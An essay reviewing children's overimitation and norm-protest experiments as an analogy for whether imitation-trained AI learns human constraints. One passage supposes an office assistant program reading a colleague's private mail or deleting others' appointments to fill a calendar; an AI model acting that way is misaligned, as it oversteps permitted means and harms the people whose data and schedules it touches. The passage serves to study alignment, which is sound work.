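# Children's overimitation and norm learning as an analogy for machine imitation learning

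## Overimitation, behavioral cloning and the argument that links them

Overimitation is copying actions that the learner could see are unnecessary for the goal. Psychologists usually study it with a puzzle box. In a typical trial, a four-year-old sits next to an adult in front of a see-through plastic box with a toy inside. The adult taps the lid with a stick, then opens a small door and takes out the toy. The child can see that the tap does nothing to the door or the toy. The adult puts the toy back and gives the child a turn. The child also taps the lid before opening the door and taking out the toy.

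In some versions of the experiment, a puppet then takes a turn, skips the tap and goes straight for the door. *The Rationality of (Over)imitation* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) describes a typical procedure in which children often object unprompted, and its diagram gives the example "You have to knock!" The puppet can open the door without knocking, but the child seems to think that there is a right way to do it and that the puppet got it wrong.

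Engineers train many AI systems, including language models, to copy what people do. If children learn rules as well as skills by copying, a machine that copies people might also learn human rules, including rules about what one must not do. That inference has several steps, some of which are not about children.

### The psychologists' terms, and two from philosophy

The demonstrator is the person the learner copies. An irrelevant action is a step in the demonstration that does nothing to achieve the visible goal, such as the tap. Emulating means reproducing the result of a demonstration by whatever means work, without copying the actions, as when a learner skips the tap and still gets the toy.

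Zimmer (2005), a science journalist, described in *The New York Times* how his daughter Charlotte took part in an early study at Yale. At her first session, nobody showed her how to open the box, and she tore the whole front open at its Velcro tabs and grabbed the toy turtle inside. At the second, a student slid back a bolt and tapped the top of the box before opening the door, and Charlotte copied every irrelevant step. One child's case cannot establish how common the behavior is, but it illustrates why researchers compare children who have seen a demonstration with children who have not. Charlotte had already reached the turtle by herself, so not knowing another way to get it cannot explain why she copied the tapping.

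*'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019), defines overimitation fairly narrowly. It excludes copying every action on an opaque box, because the child cannot tell whether a bolt, for example, holds the door shut, and copying everything is then ordinary learning about how an object works. It also excludes odd methods that work. When an adult switches on a lamp with her forehead and a toddler copies her, the method is clumsy, but it does turn on the lamp.

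A child who can see inside an object may still not understand how it works. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, point out that many studies assume children understand an object if it is physically transparent, even though children misjudge which actions matter on very simple objects. Hoehl and colleagues raise a similar worry that a child who knows about remote controls might reasonably suspect that a bolt on the outside of an object affects the inside.

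A norm is a shared standard of how people ought to act. Breaking it counts as a mistake or a wrong, and others may enforce it by correcting whoever breaks it. This makes a norm more than a regularity. Most people in an office may drink coffee at ten, but a colleague who drinks tea has broken no norm, while one who jumps the queue for the coffee machine has. The puppet helps distinguish norms from habits, because children could copy the tap out of habit, but objecting when the puppet leaves it out suggests that they are applying a standard.

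Two more terms come from moral philosophy. A side constraint is a limit on which means one may use, and it holds even when breaking it would serve the goal better. Restraint means forgoing an available and useful action because of a side constraint. Suppose a man running for a train could catch it by vaulting the ticket barrier. He shows restraint if he waits at the gate because he accepts a rule against vaulting barriers, but not if he waits because his knee is bad or a guard is looking, even though he would look the same on film in all three cases.

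### Where the word comes from, and why some researchers dislike it

Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, psychologists at the University of St Andrews, first tested the behavior systematically in 2005, with children and chimpanzees. Hoehl and colleagues credit the term "overimitation" to Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), who introduced it as their own in *The hidden structure of overimitation*. Lyons and colleagues argued that children copy useless steps because they mistake them for causes. But Zimmer had already used the verb "overimitate" in print in December 2005, when he described the work that Lyons was then doing.

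Hoehl and colleagues trace one complaint about the word "overimitation" to a 2014 paper by Gardiner. The complaint is that "over" suggests children do more than they saw, when they copy it precisely. Others have tried "indiscriminate imitation" and "blanket copying", but Hoehl and colleagues keep "overimitation" simply because scores of studies already use it.

Keupp and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that "overimitation" is a misnomer. The word implies that the child has made a mistake, and they argue that this is true only if getting the toy efficiently is the only sensible aim. Kicking an object across a room is a poor way to tidy up, but kicking is essential to football. Similarly, a child who treats opening the box as something like a game makes no mistake by tapping it.

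If Lyons, Young and Keil are right, the child taps because of a false belief about how the box works and so learns a mistake about physics from the adult, whereas if Keupp and colleagues are right, the child learns a convention. This difference matters for the analogy because only the convention looks much like what one would hope to find in a well-behaved machine.

Marsh and colleagues note that researchers have also stretched the term "overimitation" to cover copying the choice of a tool, or the number of times the demonstrator repeated an action. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, define it as the near-identical reproduction of a whole sequence. Yet they point out that typical scoring would give a child who taps once with the stick in her fist the same mark as a child who reproduces three taps and the exact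 grip. Studies of overimitation may therefore be measuring somewhat different things.

### Behavioral cloning

Behavioral cloning trains a policy to predict what a demonstrator does in each situation. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps situations to probabilities of actions. The training method is supervised learning, which adjusts the network until its outputs match a set of worked examples. To clone a driver, engineers record the view of the road and the position of the steering wheel at each moment, then train a network to predict the wheel's position from the view. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988, as an early example. Its makers had it mimic human driving because good driving is very hard to write down as a formula.

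Behavioral cloning does not model what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes it as learning a mapping from states to actions with no explicit model of the reward, the quantity that measures success. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the learner likewise learns from demonstrations alone, without ever observing a reward. Such data don't distinguish the driver's movements that serve the journey from those that are personal habits. A system trained to clone the adult at the puzzle box would learn to predict the tap on the lid in the same way as the opening of the door, which clearly resembles overimitation.

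Language models start out the same way. In pre-training, engineers train a network on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training it on a much smaller set of example answers. Sun and van der Schaar treat both stages as behavioral cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes fine-tuning as teaching the model to copy the expert's path, but not why that path was good or what to do when no example fits. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs score well. Reinforcement learning is not imitation in this sense, so the analogy concerns what a model has learned before that stage.

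### What a learner of goals alone would do

Machines can also learn from people in a way that looks more like emulation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a demonstrator's behavior. A policy trained to maximize that reward can then use different actions from the demonstrator's. Sun and van der Schaar contrast this method with imitation, which tries to recover the behavior directly.

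If the inferred reward contained only the visible goal, the learner would use any means that worked. Charlotte's first attempt at the box, when she tore open the front and took out the turtle, is a harmless example. If only getting the turtle mattered, wrecking the box would have been just as good a solution. Similarly, an office assistant program that has learned from people only that meetings should end up in the calendar might read a colleague's private mail to find a free hour, or delete somebody else's appointment. Nothing in the goal rules this out, and a more capable program would find more such shortcuts.

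An inferred reward could include penalties for means such as reading other people's mail, but the learner has to get those penalties from somewhere, and people rarely list the means they would never consider. If copying carried such limits over without anyone having to spell them out, it would spare developers a very hard specification problem. If it does not, anyone who counts on it lacks a safeguard they think they have.

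### The argument in five steps

Written out, the analogy runs as follows:

1. Children copy actions they can see are useless.
2. They treat these actions as binding, on other people as well as on themselves.
3. Copying is what produces the binding force.
4. What holds for added actions holds for restraint.
5. Machine imitation resembles the child's in the respects that matter.

So training a machine to copy people passes on their constraints.

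Two weaker claims are easy to mistake for this one. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) want AI research to borrow more from developmental psychology. They expect that robots able to learn human values and moral norms could work within the constraints those values set, but this leaves open whether copying would be enough to teach them. In *Claude's constitution*, a document about the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given the human text in its training. But a model can have a concept such as trespass without following the norm against it.

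Puzzle-box experiments test step 1, the claim that children copy actions they can see are useless. Marsh and colleagues explain why it is hard to tell whether children can see this. Comparisons between species and between societies show how far the finding extends, which matters if the claim is about imitation in general and not just about preschoolers in a few rich countries.

The main evidence that children treat the copied actions as binding is that they protest when a puppet or person leaves one out. Copying alone would not show this, because, as Keupp and colleagues point out, a child may also copy to bond with the demonstrator or because they believe that the tap works. Hoehl and colleagues argue that a wish to bond does not by itself explain why a child would correct a third party. A false belief about causes might explain it, since a child who thought the tap was needed would tell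 the puppet to tap. However, Hoehl and colleagues add that protests may continue after the puppet has reached its goal, which such a belief explains less well.

Step 3 is the easiest to overlook. Copying and rule-following could go together because copying creates the rule, or because the child first decides that there is a rule and copies for that reason. Keupp and colleagues favor something like the second explanation, in which the child sees the activity as a convention and therefore copies it faithfully. If so, a machine might copy the same actions without seeing any convention in them. Experiments that change the setting, such as what the adult calls the activity or who is watching, can show whether copying and protest rise and fall together. Cases where children enforce a rule they have never copied would also be relevant evidence.

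Step 4 moves from doing something unnecessary to not doing something useful. These may be more alike than they seem, because a child who taps first has also passed up the quicker way in. But the tap takes only a second or two, and the child saw it happen. Restraint is often invisible, since the man at the ticket barrier looks like anyone else waiting at the gate. The most direct tests show children somebody resisting a tempting action or breaking a rule, then record what the children do.

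Evidence on step 5 has to come from studies of machines. Studies of cloned policies can show what a network learns from demonstrations, and whether it responds to the same cues as the demonstrator or to features that happened to accompany them. Other tests place artificial agents in a community with rules and measure whether the agents follow them, especially when breaking them would be to the agent's advantage. Which resemblances "matter" depends on the answer to step 3. If a child's sense of the rule comes from copying alone, a cloned policy could reasonably be called the same kind of learner. If it comes from working out what the adult intends, or from other people's corrections, the machine needs some counterpart to those as well. Human text is full of people correcting one another, so one cannot assume that a language model lacks such a counterpart.

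## Puzzle-box experiments on copying useless actions

The first systematic test was designed to explain why chimpanzees had copied a demonstrator's actions in some experiments but found their own way to the food in others, mostly ones with tools. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)*, suspected that it depended on whether the animals could see what the tool was doing. A chimpanzee that can see this has no need to copy the details, but copying everything is safer when it can't.

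Horner and Whiten built two small plastic boxes, identical except that one was transparent and the other opaque. A bolt covered a hole in the top, and a door covered a hole in the front. The front hole led to a tube with a reward at the bottom. A barrier inside stopped any tool put through the top hole from reaching the tube, which was visible in the transparent box. The demonstrator hit the bolt with a metal rod, removed the bolt and poked the rod into the top hole. Then she opened the door, put the rod in at the front and pulled out the reward.

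The learners were twelve chimpanzees aged two to six, at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, and sixteen children between 41 and 59 months old, at two Scottish nurseries. Each watched three demonstrations before a first turn and one more before each of the next two turns, then went through the same routine with the other box. Half of each group began with the opaque box. The measure was the share of all rod insertions that went into the useless top hole, and these are the medians:

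| Learners | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box copied the useless pokes, then almost stopped once they could see inside. Those that began with the transparent box mostly kept ignoring the useless top hole when they moved to the opaque one, perhaps because they already knew how the box worked. The children did not treat the two boxes significantly differently. A learner who poked once into each hole would score 50 percent, so the typical child poked the useless hole more often than the useful one.

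Horner and Whiten also checked that the chimpanzees understood enough to have a good reason for leaving out the pokes. Given one rake that would touch a piece of food and another that would miss it, the chimpanzees picked the right one a median of 80 percent of the time. With a transparent barrier in front of some of the food, they chose correctly 75 percent of the time. Later work on apes has not overturned the contrast with children, and *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, found no evidence that apes copy visibly irrelevant actions.

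The children might have copied simply out of obedience. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying, and they were eager to show her how well they could do it. For the main experiment, she therefore told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get their reward (a sticker), said that she would not be able to see them, and left the room while a hidden camera recorded them. The children usually put the bolt and door back before calling her in, so she would have found no trace of what they had done. Showing off to her is therefore an unlikely explanation, though they may still have wanted to please her, since a child may go on doing what an adult seemed to want after she has gone.

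Only eight children were tested in each order, and the experiment was not designed to find out why they copied. Horner and Whiten thought the most likely reason was that children attend closely to what a demonstrator does and assume it is intentional. They pointed to an earlier study by Want and Harris, in which three-year-olds left out useless steps if the demonstrator had said "Oops" after them.

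### Training children to spot "silly" steps

If children copy useless steps because they mistake them for causes, as Lyons, Young and Keil proposed, then discouraging the copying should have little effect, because the steps would still seem necessary. *The hidden structure of overimitation* reports several attempts to discourage it, most of which failed.

An experimenter first gave 63 children aged three to five a lesson in spotting useless actions. He took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers, usually adding a pointless action, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. After each demonstration he asked the children which actions he had to do and which were "silly", praised right answers and corrected wrong ones. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again mixing necessary and useless actions. Finally, he told the child to get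 the turtle out in any way the child liked, and left.

The lesson did little to stop the children from copying useless steps. Across three objects, the odds of working the useless part were between 5 and 147 times as high for children who had seen the object opened as for children who had had the lesson but had not seen it opened. Few children in the second group touched the useless parts when they worked out how to open the objects themselves, which shows that the objects were not too hard. Children who got the top score for spotting silly steps copied just as often as the rest, so the copiers were not just those who had failed to follow the lesson.

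In the covert test that followed, the experimenter announced that the study was over and gave the child a prize. An assistant carried the objects back in, supposedly for the next participant. As the experimenter packed up, he pretended to worry that the assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check while he did other things. This gave the child a practical errand and a reason to hurry. On two of the objects, the children copied about as often as before, with no statistically detectable difference. On the third, copying dropped sharply but was still four times as common as among children who had never seen a demonstration.

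The experimenter warned a new group of 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra", like the feather, and firmly told them to leave it out. They still copied, and Lyons and colleagues found no significant drop compared with the children who had heard no warning. Their conclusion that the warning made no difference is a little too strong. The groups were small, and for one of the two objects a difference as large as the one they observed would occur by chance only about one time in ten. The warning may well have reduced the copying somewhat, though it clearly did not stop it.

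Copying did stop when the useless action took place on a separate object. The last puzzle, the Igloo, had two halves and a removable connector. The experimenter did something useless to one half and took the turtle out of the other. When the connector joined the halves, children often copied the useless action. When he had removed the connector, they did so no more often than children who had seen no demonstration, even though his movements were the same in both conditions. Children who copy for fun, or to be like the adult, would have no obvious reason to treat the two conditions differently.

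### Two causal explanations

Lyons and colleagues call their explanation automatic causal encoding. When a child watches an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object, the child involuntarily registers each action as a cause of the result. This is usually a good way to learn, because children cannot see how zips, locks and light switches work, and most of what adults do to such things has a purpose. But it occasionally leads a child to believe that a useless action helped cause the result. Telling the child to ignore silly steps does not correct this belief, because the child does not think the step is silly.

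The explanation also accounts for the Igloo results. Even three-month-old babies react with surprise when one object seems to move another without touching it. If children don't accept that objects can affect each other without contact, they never register the useless action on the separate half as a cause.

The children seem to have thought about efficiency, at least a little. On one object the useless step was to turn a wire cage, and some children saw the experimenter turn it by an awkward handle near the axis. Of those who copied the turn, 78 percent found an easier grip. They still made the pointless change to the object but improved the way of making it, as people do with a step they believe is necessary.

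In 2005, Whiten and two co-authors proposed a second explanation, that children follow a rule of thumb. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) call this rule "copy-all, refine later" in *Social Learning in the Real-World*. The child copies everything at first, then drops the steps that she learns from experience are unnecessary. On this view, she can slide the bolt without believing that it does anything, because it might and sliding it takes very little effort. Similarly, a cook following a recipe for the first time may rest the dough for twenty minutes without knowing why.

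If encoding is automatic, nearly all children should copy the extra steps and keep copying them with practice, whereas if children follow a rule of thumb, some may skip a step or stop copying it later. The drop in copying on one object in the covert test looks like refinement, because the children had already opened that object once themselves. But the other two objects showed no clear drop, and the children in Horner and Whiten's study showed no sign of refining what they copied over six turns. However, those children saw a new demonstration before every turn, which may have led them to think the extra steps still mattered.

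In a 2011 study by Lyons and colleagues, children raced an orangutan puppet to get a reward out of a box. According to Hoehl and colleagues, the children stuck to the inefficient method even though they lost repeatedly. Children who believed the extra steps were necessary would be expected to do this, but Hoehl and colleagues suggest that they may instead have taken the steps to be rules that also applied to the orangutan, and thought they were playing fair. These children stood to lose only a game against a puppet. *Children's distinct drive to reproduce costly rituals* (Zhao, Fong and colleagues, 2025) found that four- to six-year-olds would also give up stickers to copy steps, but only if the steps looked like a ritual.

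### Useless steps that cannot be causes

If children copy a useless action because they think it helps open the box, they should stop copying it when it clearly cannot help. One way to test this is to demonstrate the action after the box is already open. In *The Perpetuation of Ritualistic Actions*, Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins (2014) had an adult open a box with a tool and then, with the lid open and the toy within reach, perform a pointless action such as tapping the box three times.

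The four-year-olds each opened two boxes, so they could copy the pointless action up to twice. They copied it 1.79 times on average when the adult did it before opening the box, and 1.23 times when she did it afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about fifteen children in a group it could easily be real. Moving the action to the end probably reduced copying without coming close to eliminating it. A third group also saw the pointless action last, but opened the box to help another adult who was looking for her toy. They averaged 0.87, and six of the fifteen still copied the action on both boxes.

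Automatic causal encoding could still explain the copying, because the toy was still in the box and children might have thought the taps helped get it out. Nielsen and colleagues consider that highly unlikely, since the children could simply take the toy. An earlier experiment in the same paper also weakens this explanation. There, too, some children had to open the box for an adult who wanted her toy back, and many of them put the tool aside and used their hands. Yet they copied the pointless taps about as often as children in an ordinary demonstration. They had noticed that using the tool was clumsy, but they kept the taps, which did nothing. The children in the second experiment did not drop the tool, so the finding needs to be replicated.

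Another way to test the causal accounts is to ask children what they think of the action. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh and colleagues gave 94 children aged five to eight very simple tasks with no hidden mechanism. In one task, a demonstrator unclipped the fastenings on a box, tapped the top twice with a finger and took off the lid, and the child then had to get a toy duck out of the box. In another, the child had to fold a paper fan. The experimenter asked for each result "as quickly as you can", but 62 percent of the children still copied at least one useless action, and older children copied more than younger ones.

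Afterwards the children rated each action on a scale from a smartly dressed man (sensible) to a clown (silly). Children who had copied a useless action rated it sillier, relative to the necessary actions, than children who had left it out. A child who thought the tap had a causal role should have rated it sensible. The link was weak, right at the usual threshold of significance, and since the ratings came last, doing the action may have made its silliness more obvious. Even without the link, a purely causal account would not easily explain why many children copied the tap and also rated it silly.

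Marsh and colleagues allow for the possibility that younger children copy because they misunderstand which actions cause the result, while older children copy for social reasons. Lyons and colleagues tested children aged three to five, so their results need not conflict with those of Marsh and colleagues. However, the four-year-olds in Nielsen's study copied actions that came too late to open anything, which is evidence against the idea that younger children copy because they misunderstand causes.

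Froese and Leavens (2014) reverse the causal explanation in *The direct perception hypothesis*. They argue that people normally see what somebody is trying to do and pay little attention to the exact movements. When an action makes no sense, the movements stand out, and a child has good reason to copy them closely because a deliberate action that looks pointless is very often a custom. This would explain why children copy actions they call silly. It might also help explain an extreme case they mention, in which a three-year-old saw someone twist a useless pin 16 times and then twisted it 161 times. But they expect copying to fall with age as customs become familiar, and it rose with age among Marsh's schoolchildren.

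The Igloo experiment is still the best evidence that children's beliefs about causes affect what they copy. In a later experiment that Hoehl and colleagues describe, children who were alone with the box were least likely to copy clapping, or tapping a tool against the hand, and more likely to copy pressing something on the box. But in several other studies, where the experimenter stayed in the room, children copied actions with no physical connection to the reward. Children seem to need little encouragement to copy an action that might have an effect, but they need some social reason to copy one that obviously cannot.

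### Copying when nobody seems to be studying it

These results come from experiments, which are an odd situation for a child. An adult she hardly knows performs a strange routine and then watches her, or seems to lose interest. Hoehl and colleagues point out that the child may repeat the whole routine to show that she was paying attention. The toys and the friendly atmosphere may also suggest a game with rules. In one study they cite, children passed useless actions along a chain of learners more faithfully when the first demonstration was playful than when it was serious.

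To study copying outside the laboratory, Whiten and colleagues placed a transparent box of the same design among the puzzles and games in a visitor area at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a researcher who looked like any other visitor slid out the bolt, poked the rod into the useless top hole, opened the door and drew out a card. She laughed at what was written on it, put everything back and walked away. She did not speak to the visitor or offer anyone a turn. Afterwards, everyone whose data were used said they had not known they were in a study.

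Of the 100 people who had seen her open the box, 84 copied some or all of the useless actions. Of the 121 visitors who opened the box without first seeing anyone do it, only 18 performed any such actions. The study's 93 adults copied as much as the children, which is another difficulty for Froese and Leavens. Most of the copiers even moved the bolt the way they had seen, by pushing or dragging it.

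The comparison has some flaws. Visitors who reached the box before the researcher could start went into the group without a demonstration, so that group may have contained more impatient people. The researchers who scored the visitors also knew what each visitor had seen. Neither flaw could plausibly produce a gap between 84 and 15 percent. A bigger limitation is that a puzzle box in a games area still invites people to play. The zoo study shows that people copy useless actions even when they don't know they are in an experiment, but it doesn't show that they would do so when opening a parcel or catching a bus.

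A study of younger children suggests the opposite. In *The influence of peers on the tendency of 3- and 4-year-old children*, McGuigan and Robertson (2015) used children instead of adults as demonstrators. Children who had been opening the box efficiently began copying the useless actions after seeing more of their peers perform them, but stopped when they had a last turn in private after the experiment was officially over. McGuigan and Robertson attributed the change to conformity, because the children copied only when it counted as joining in.

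This seems to contradict the covert test with the turtles, where children of about the same age kept copying after the experiment had supposedly ended. But the children in McGuigan and Robertson's study had already got the reward without the extra steps, so they could hardly have believed the steps were necessary, and they could return to the shorter method once others left. The children looking for turtles had never opened those objects the short way. The demonstrators' age may also matter, since a four-year-old has less reason to assume that another four-year-old knows what she is doing.

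The laboratory probably does raise the rate of copying, then, although nobody has measured by how much. It does not create the behavior.

### One action, several possible reasons

Counts of the useless taps and pokes that children copy provide nearly all the evidence needed for the first step of the analogy. The later steps depend on why the children copy them, which the counts don't establish.

Children's stated reasons only partly explain why they copy useless actions. Hoehl and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Kenward, Karlsson and Persson in which five-year-olds said beforehand what they would do and why. They could easily explain the necessary action, but many who intended to perform the useless one said they did not know why, and many were unsure whether it was needed. These answers suggest that the children did not firmly believe the useless action worked. They could reflect either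 a cautious rule of thumb or a convention the children had learned but could not put into words.

Whiten and colleagues argue that convention is an unlikely explanation for the copying at the zoo. People might take an action to be a convention because they have seen many others do it, or because the demonstrator signals that it is one. The zoo visitors saw one stranger do it once, and she gave no such signal. Froese and Leavens, however, cite evidence that children will treat a single unnecessary action as a convention without any teaching, as long as somebody does it on purpose. If they are right, one stranger may have been enough. Counting how many visitors slid the bolt cannot settle this, because both sides expect people to slide it. They disagree about how those people would react if the next visitor left the bolt alone, and the protest experiments measure that kind of reaction.

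## Protest experiments on whether children treat copied actions as rules

To find out whether a child regards a step as a rule, psychologists let the child watch someone else leave it out. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) developed the standard method in *The Sources of Normativity*, while studying games rather than overimitation. They needed a test for children too young to interview, and they thought copying was not enough evidence because a child may copy what people usually do without thinking there is a right way to do it.

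### A puppet that gets the game wrong

One game used a building block and a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end. An adult showed the child two ways to get the block into the gutter, by pushing it along the board with a wooden bat and by tilting the board so that the block slid in. In the main condition, she called the pushing "daxing", a made-up word, and treated the tilting as a mistake. In the control condition, she presented both as things one could do and named neither. Then the child had a turn.

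A puppet called Max then arrived and tilted the board. In the main condition he first announced that he was going to dax, and in the control condition he said only that he was going to show the child something. His movements were the same in both conditions, so a child who simply disliked tilting should have objected equally often in each.

Coders sorted the children's objections from the videos. They counted an objection as normative if the child talked about a right or wrong way of doing things, as in "It does not go like this!" They classed orders such as "Take the stick!" separately, as imperative protest, because a child may order a puppet about just to get what she wants.

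The 24 three-year-olds used normative wording significantly more often when tilting was a mistake, but the 24 two-year-olds did not. When the coders also counted orders as protests, children across both ages protested more in the main condition. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, estimate from the published averages that the three-year-olds protested normatively at about half of the mistakes.

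In a second experiment, another 24 three-year-olds all learned the same game, daxing, in which a player could put a block through a hole in a wall only after a two-colored block had landed blue side up. Max ignored the rule and built something with the blocks. The children objected much more if he had said he was going to dax than if he had said he would rather build. They evidently thought that anyone who joined the game had to follow its rules, but not that the blocks were only for daxing. Two-year-olds made the same distinction in a simpler version, but they protested with orders rather than normative wording.

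When a child protests at Max tilting the board, psychologists take it as a sign that she is applying a rule to him. Self-interest is a poor explanation, because she loses nothing, as she would if somebody took her biscuit, and nobody has asked her to supervise him. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) call this grasp of norms "agent-neutral", meaning that the rule holds for whoever is playing.

A child's silence is harder to interpret than a protest, because some of the quiet children may have noticed that Max was daxing wrongly but been too shy to say so. Before the games, Max had made some practical mistakes, such as forgetting a tool he needed, and the children who spoke up then also protested more later.

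### From games to useless steps

Kenward, Karlsson and Persson brought norms into the study of overimitation in 2011, with the interviews in which many children who planned to do a useless step could not say why. According to Hoehl and colleagues, Kenward's team concluded that three- and five-year-olds had learned that one should do the step, but not whether it was a custom or a practical requirement. This fits what the children said, but a child's plans for her own turn do not show whether she would insist that others do the step too.

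In a 2012 study by Kenward, summarized by Brandl and colleagues, three- to five-year-olds criticized a puppet for not knocking on a jewel before putting it back, even though the knocking was useless. They objected significantly more when the puppet was simply incompetent and tried to polish the jewels with a black marker instead of a cloth.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) ran the most informative experiment, reported in *Why do children overimitate*, to test what they call the normative account of overimitation. On this account, a child who watches an adult tap a box and then open it sees the tap and the opening as parts of a single activity. She may know that the tap does not open the box, but she thinks the activity includes it, much as a football match includes a kick-off. If the account is right, she should object when someone sets out to do the same activity and leaves out the tap,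 and she should object more if the adult presented it as an activity with its own method.

Forty-eight three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds each played three games. In one, the adult turned a clock hand on a separate box, then lifted barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. In the "method" condition, she first showed the child that the apparatus could ring a bell. She then said she would show the child something else, announced "now I'm going to dax", and performed the whole sequence. In the "goal" condition, she skipped the preview, said she was going to ring the bell, and performed the same sequence.

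The child had a turn while the adult pretended to be busy writing. Next a puppet played twice, once with the clock hand and once without, and the bell rang both times. After each turn, the adult asked the child whether the puppet had done it correctly. Finally the child had another turn.

All 95 children copied a useless action at least once on their first turns at the games, and all but one did so on their second turns. They protested clearly on 29 percent of the turns in which the puppet left out the useless action, and about half of the children did so at least once. They hardly ever protested when the puppet included it. The way the adult introduced the activity did not significantly affect how much the children copied, but they protested omissions more in the method condition than in the goal condition. They used normative wording in 84 percent of all their clear protests.

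Only the older children's answers to the adult's question followed the same pattern. A child who guessed would have called the omission wrong and the full sequence right a quarter of the time. Five-year-olds gave this pair of answers significantly more often than that in both conditions, but three-year-olds didn't in either. Keupp and colleagues suspect the question was too verbal for three-year-olds, who mostly answered "correct" to everything. That seems likely, since the younger children's spontaneous protests had shown some sense of a mistake.

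The repeated questions may also have increased protest. By the second game, a child had already heard an adult ask twice whether the puppet had played correctly, which suggests that there is a correct way to play. But the adult asked in both conditions, so the questions cannot easily explain why protest was more common in one of them.

### Other things a protest could mean

Brandl and colleagues doubt that protest alone is good evidence of normative understanding. A child who says "You have to do it like this" may be advising a puppet that seems unable to manage. They cite a 2013 study by Tuncgenc and colleagues, in which a puppet with its hands tied together tried to use the stick, failed, did the wrong action and announced that it had daxed. Two- and three-year-olds offered more help than usual, but used normative wording at least as often as when the puppet could have played properly.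 Coders therefore cannot tell a reproach from a helpful correction by the words. But even advice presupposes a right way of doing the thing, so this objection counts more against the idea that children blame the puppet than against the idea that they apply a standard to it.

Another possibility is that the child is defending the adult's authority. When Brandl and colleagues repeated the daxing experiment, many children first looked at the experimenter and began to correct the puppet only when she ignored them. They may have thought the puppet was disobeying her, rather than breaking a rule that also applied to her. Brandl and colleagues suggest looking for signs that a child thinks a rule limits the people in charge. They imagine a girl who knows that lights go out at eight. When her mother comes in too early, the girl looks at the clock before she complains, because under the rule her mother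 may not turn off the light until eight.

Their third alternative is that the child has noticed a mismatch between what Max says and what he does, since he says he is going to dax and then does something else. To test this, Brandl and colleagues acted out a story with toy figures for 37 children aged three to five, nearly all of whom could state the rules for crossing at a traffic light. When a figure said it would cross the road and crossed on red, only five children (14 percent) commented on it, and only one used normative wording. When the light was green and the figure said it would cross the road but walked across the yard instead, 15 children (41 percent) commented, six of them in normative terms.

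This result is striking because crossing on red is much more serious than walking across a yard. The story format does not seem to explain it. When Brandl and colleagues acted out the daxing game with miniature figures for 32 other children, 47 percent made a normative protest, about the rate they had estimated for the original. However, children may expect someone to cross on red in a story about a traffic light, and may wait to see what happens to him.

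The same problem affects Keupp and colleagues' comparison. In the goal condition, the puppet said it would ring the bells and rang them. In the method condition, it said it would dax and then left out part of what the child had learned to call daxing. Children may have protested more in this condition because the puppet misused the word. But five-year-olds in the goal condition also tended to call the omission wrong, and a mismatch between words and actions does not explain those answers, because there the puppet did exactly what it said it would.

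Puppets may not be good stand-ins for people in these experiments. Researchers often use them because children may find them less intimidating than adults, which presumably makes them easier to correct. But *Children Overimitate Adults and Peers More Than Puppets* (2022), a study of 72 German children aged four to six, found that children copied unnecessary actions less from puppets than from people. Children may also treat puppets differently when correcting them. The warm-up, in which the puppet repeatedly makes mistakes, may also encourage children to see it as someone who needs help.

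Other critics accept that children protest about rules but question what kind of rules these are. Some rules define an activity. *Young Children Enforce Social Norms* (2012) gives the example of moving a pawn backward, which is not a move in chess. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that such rules are not social norms, and that studies of games therefore reveal little about how children understand social norms. Brandl and colleagues cite the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's demanding definition, under which people follow a social norm partly because they believe that others expect them to. A three-year-old could learn what counts as daxing without any such belief.

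A game rule is still a norm, but an undemanding one. Failing to turn the clock hand harms nobody, and anyone who dislikes the rule can play something else. Most limits that people would want a machine to observe are neither harmless to break nor optional, so a child's insistence on turning a clock hand is only indirect evidence about them.

### How the rival explanations fare

A child might also correct the puppet out of a mistaken belief that the bell won't ring unless the clock hand is turned. Keupp and colleagues therefore counted separately the protests made after the bell had rung, when the child had seen that it rang without the clock hand. The children still protested, and again did so more in the method condition. Most also turned the clock hand themselves after watching the puppet succeed without it.

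The protests could still reflect a causal belief, since one success without the useless action does not refute it. Someone who thinks an old engine needs warming up will not change her mind because her neighbor once drove off without doing so, and she may still tell him he was wrong. Children also copied significantly less on their second turns, as one would expect if some had revised a belief about what the useless action did. But the useless actions in this experiment took place on separate objects, where automatic causal encoding predicts little copying. A causal belief also does not explain the effect of the introduction. Children in the method condition had seen the bell ring before the demonstration began, so they had, if anything, less reason to think that it depended on the clock hand.

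Keupp and colleagues also consider whether children might believe that the copied actions have a hidden effect, as people who perform a ritual for good health do. They find this far-fetched for a game with a marble, but they accept that mistakes about cause and effect probably play a larger part when a child cannot see how an object works.

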